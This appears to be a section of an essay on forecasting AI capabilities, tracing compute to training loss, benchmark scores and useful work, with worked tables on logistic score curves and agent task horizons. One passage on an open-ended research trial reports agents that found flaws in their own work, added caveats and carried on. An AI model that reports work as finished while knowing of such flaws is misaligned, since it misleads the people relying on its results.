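A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute developers will use in 2028 would still have to work out what their models will be able to do. For capability forecasts, the fourth premise therefore depends on three conversions, each less reliable than the one before. More compute and better methods lower a model's *training loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to score higher on benchmarks, and models with higher scores tend to do more useful work.

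### From compute to training loss

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the piece that comes next. Researchers often quote *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

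Loss falls smoothly as compute grows. To a good approximation,

loss = E + A × F^(−b)

Here F is training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Developers estimate E, A and b from small models, then use the curve to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. If b is 0.05, for example, a fivefold increase in compute removes about 8% of the gap between the loss and E.

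This link is the most predictable one as long as the data and methods stay the same. When they change, the constants change too, and outsiders rarely learn the new values. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same.

Even a perfect forecast of loss reveals little about a model's particular abilities. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can get much better at algebra while its loss hardly changes. Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect anything the model learns in post-training.

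### How steady progress bends a benchmark score

The equation behind the ECI, introduced earlier, gives benchmark scores an S-shape. It can also be written in terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

If capability C rises by the same amount every year, the odds grow by the same factor every year. The table shows how one year of progress changes a model's score on three tests of different difficulty if that factor is three.

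| Test | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1.5% | 4.4% | 3 points |
| Medium | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Very easy | 95.6% | 98.5% | 3 points |

The model improved equally in all three cases, but AI progress might look very small to someone who watched only the very hard test and very large to someone who watched only the medium one.

A single test passes through all these stages over several years. In the next table, the odds again triple every year, and a forecaster predicts each score by assuming last year's gain in points will repeat.

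| Year | Actual score | Straight-line forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | – | – |
| 1 | 3.6% | – | – |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 4 points too low |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 9 points too low |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 10 points too low |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | None |
| 6 | 90% | 100% | 10 points too high |
| 7 | 96.4% | 105% | 9 points too high |
| 8 | 98.8% | 103% | 4 points too high |

The forecaster guesses too low three times, then too high three times, even though the pace of progress never changed. Surveys tend to ask about new benchmarks with low scores, so forecasters who extend scores in a straight line will guess too low on most of the questions. Their errors could look like neglect of growth even if they studied the past scores carefully.

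Extending the logarithm of the odds would have given the right answer every year. But the odds are hard to measure at the bottom of the curve, where an early forecast would be most useful. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets three right instead of one appears to be a full year ahead, but the difference may be luck. Ho and colleagues similarly suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. At the top of the curve, errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep scores from ever reaching 100%.

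### What research on compute and scores has found

Several researchers have predicted scores directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. In a 2024 study of language model benchmarks, David Owen found that this made scores moderately predictable, according to the summary by Ho and colleagues. Owen also noted that forecasts are especially hard before scores reach the steep part of a benchmark's curve.

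Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors added that predictability depends on how a test awards credit. If a test counts an answer only when all ten steps are correct, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of the problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. If the test gave credit for each step, the score would rise more gently, from 80% to 95%.

Yangjun Ruan and co-authors (2024) found that a few underlying factors account for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. Within some model families, these factors rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Models in the same family share data and methods, so a gain from better methods is easier to mistake for a gain from compute when comparing models from different families.

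In a simple comparison by Epoch AI, newer models beat older ones that had used the same training compute, which shows the effect of better methods. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Below 10²⁴ operations, most models did little better than random guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points. On MATH Level 5 it added about 17, with much more scatter. The comparison left out many of the best models, including o1, because nobody had estimated their compute.

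Denain's figure of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute is a poor forecasting rule. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, then a model with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ should score about 57%. The leading models had reached about 85% by October 2025. A forecaster who used this rule with the correct compute would have predicted a score 28 points too low.

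Ho and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much of the overall gain comes from compute. They describe a model's capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimate that k is about 0.168. Fivefold growth in compute then adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units of capability a year, about half of the frontier's total gain of 0.55. They attribute about 0.30 units a year to better methods. The two parts add up to roughly the right total, but this is no independent confirmation, because the method credits b with whatever compute does not explain.

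How much of the gain comes from compute is also uncertain. The estimate of k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so compute's share could be anywhere from a third to three-fifths. The central estimate for improvement in algorithmic efficiency is a factor of 6 a year, but the range is 1 to 50.

Researchers calculate efficiency from results, so a forecaster can't solve this problem by adding the growth of efficiency to the growth of compute. The past rate of efficiency growth is a useful guide if it continues, but a new method's contribution becomes known only after someone has tested the models that use it.

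Predicting scores on individual benchmarks adds further error. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number in Ho and colleagues' equation accounted for about 81% of the variation between models, and on those with more than 25 it accounted for 71%. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second factor in much the same data, which he called "Claudiness", a tendency to be strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Forecasters can't tell from total compute which skills a developer will favour.

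### Inputs that the old trend left out

Training compute does not include the compute a model uses to answer questions. This omission mattered little until late 2024, because most models answered immediately. With reasoning models, developers could raise scores without changing the training run by letting the model work longer on each question.

Training compute includes reinforcement learning, but a forecaster who tracks only the total can miss its growth. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% of a training run's compute to 10% and leaves the rest unchanged, the compute used for it grows elevenfold while the total grows by only a tenth.

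*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that AI test scores rose sharply in the first ten months of 2025, mostly without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, rose from 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%.

Someone who extrapolated only training compute couldn't have predicted this. Hints such as Minerva's gains from repeated attempts in 2022 might have led a careful forecaster to reserve some probability for a new method of this kind. But she couldn't have looked up its growth rate, because developers had barely begun to use it.

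Forecasters can know about a new input without knowing how large its effect will be. By early 2025, AI forecasters knew that companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw reasonably strong arguments that progress would be very fast, perhaps with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about three hours, so anyone who had fully believed those arguments would have guessed too high. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days instead of 210, and that none of the larger training runs had produced a very large jump.

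The compute trend also omits the software around the model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably came from code interpreters, tools that check answers, and the programs that manage a model's work, though he doesn't measure their share. If he is right, a developer can improve results substantially without training a new model.

The newest input may be AI's own research work. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the company's use of AI but called the figure very uncertain. Such work is hard to convert into progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but the company's capability index rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up is not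 the same as the whole company's.

OpenAI's figures show a similar contrast. Its agents did 0.5 working days of work per researcher each day in May 2026 and 5.7 in October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The report puts OpenAI's progress on its internal version of the ECI at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the frontier since late 2024. Agent work rose elevenfold, but OpenAI's rate of progress was only 17% higher than Epoch AI's figure. However, most of the period since August 2025 came before the rise in agent work, and research done in October can't improve a model released in August.

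### Whether extrapolating results avoids the problem

A trend in capability itself includes the effect of any new input that raises scores, whether or not anyone has identified it.

Ho and colleagues tested this by extending the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which they chose as the worst possible moment for such a forecast. Their forecast was only slightly too low a year later, while Denain's rule for compute missed by 28 points. This difference suggests that extrapolating results is safer, although the two tests use different scales.

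The forecaster still has to notice when the rate changes. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the paper's method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. In the real data, it detected a change in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That was several months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't be the whole explanation.

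Someone who kept using the slower rate would have underestimated capability by 0.34 units after a year. Under the paper's conversion from capability to METR's measure, this seemingly small error makes the forecast time horizon 3.5 times too short.

Extrapolating test results also predicts only what the chosen tests measure. A forecaster who wants to know how useful AI will be at work still has to take the last step of converting test results into usefulness, where the usual error may run in the opposite direction.

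### From test scores to useful work

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that AI is far less capable at real research than the well-known charts imply. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes tasks their own staff give it. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate comes after he raised the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

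Naam then used models' ECI scores to estimate the 80% time horizon that METR's tests would give. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did.

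Some gap was to be expected because METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) quotes METR's own account of the differences: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Lee points out that people in real workplaces often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

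OpenAI's own figures show both the progress and the weakness. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates how often agents finished research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

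From the table above, we can roughly estimate how fast the real-work horizon is growing. A logistic curve through the two groups, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these values:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, which doubles every 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents still fail many short tasks, but they improved most on longer ones, so their success rate now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Naam's conclusion about slow growth therefore depends on his choice of an 80% success rate. If METR's horizons grow equally fast at both success rates, the gap between tests and real work would widen by a factor of 1.9 a year at 50% and 6.5 at 80%.

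The estimate for 80% is much weaker, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. It is close to Naam's 16 minutes, but only his figure includes an upward adjustment, so the agreement is partly coincidence.

Naam has a good reason to prefer the stricter standard, because an agent that fails half the time needs constant checking. Marcus makes the same complaint about METR's best-known chart. But the 50% figure is a better guide to which tasks AI has begun to handle, and a forecaster who wants to know how much people will use AI might care about both measures.

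### How much of the gap is real

Naam compares task times that were measured differently. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI and Google estimate times for their own work. Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast as METR's programmer. If the difference is always tenfold, accounting for it reduces the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold.

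Even a large gap may only mean a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. Without the tenfold difference between programmers, the delay would be about six months. These estimates hold only if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on tests. At the 19-month doubling time in the table, five doublings would take nearly eight years.

The growth rate is also uncertain because researchers change what they ask for. OpenAI warned that part of its improvement might come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Suppose staff gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and working on code for running finished models (25%). If monitoring rose from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths,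 average success would rise from 36% to 47% even if the models stayed the same.

The success rate can also understate how much the models have improved if researchers keep giving agents work at the edge of what agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that researchers were handing over longer and more demanding tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes only part of this effect, since two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

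The success rates also don't measure the value of work that agents and people do together. In the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs help twice in an afternoon may still save a person most of that time. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of the team's staff and 30% of its computing power. These are stated preferences from people whose employer sells the product, but outside customers have also spent more on AI than forecasters expected.

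These replies make the size of Naam's 33-fold gap uncertain, but the difference is real, and none of them shows that a test score can stand in for useful work. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use and success, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

### Work without an answer key

Open-ended research is further from the benchmarks than the tasks in OpenAI's data are. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a Princeton-led team that included Peter Kirgis gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each attempt. The researchers who had written those two papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

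The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found the problems that the experts later raised, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents stopped with more than half their budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But these were failures of judgement, and tests with a fixed answer seldom measure judgement.

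METR has tried to measure research by its cost instead of its length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that they spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

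Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models did better, but a forecaster can't calculate a growth rate from a starting value of zero. The human cost is also very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

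Trials of the newest models suggest that they can do a wider range of tasks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026) describes a series of unusual projects given to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. From a single request, the model worked out how to control the lights on a small keyboard and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and built a newsletter for equipment sellers. The article calls the model "almost" AGI, with important gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. One enthusiast chose the projects, so they can't establish a success rate, and the business plan is useful only if somebody buys the newsletter.

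The growth rate that matters most for this question is that of the measured success rate on useful work. Forecasters could extrapolate that success rate directly, as they do with test scores, but they can't yet do so with much confidence because OpenAI's public series covers less than a year and the company changed its method during that time.
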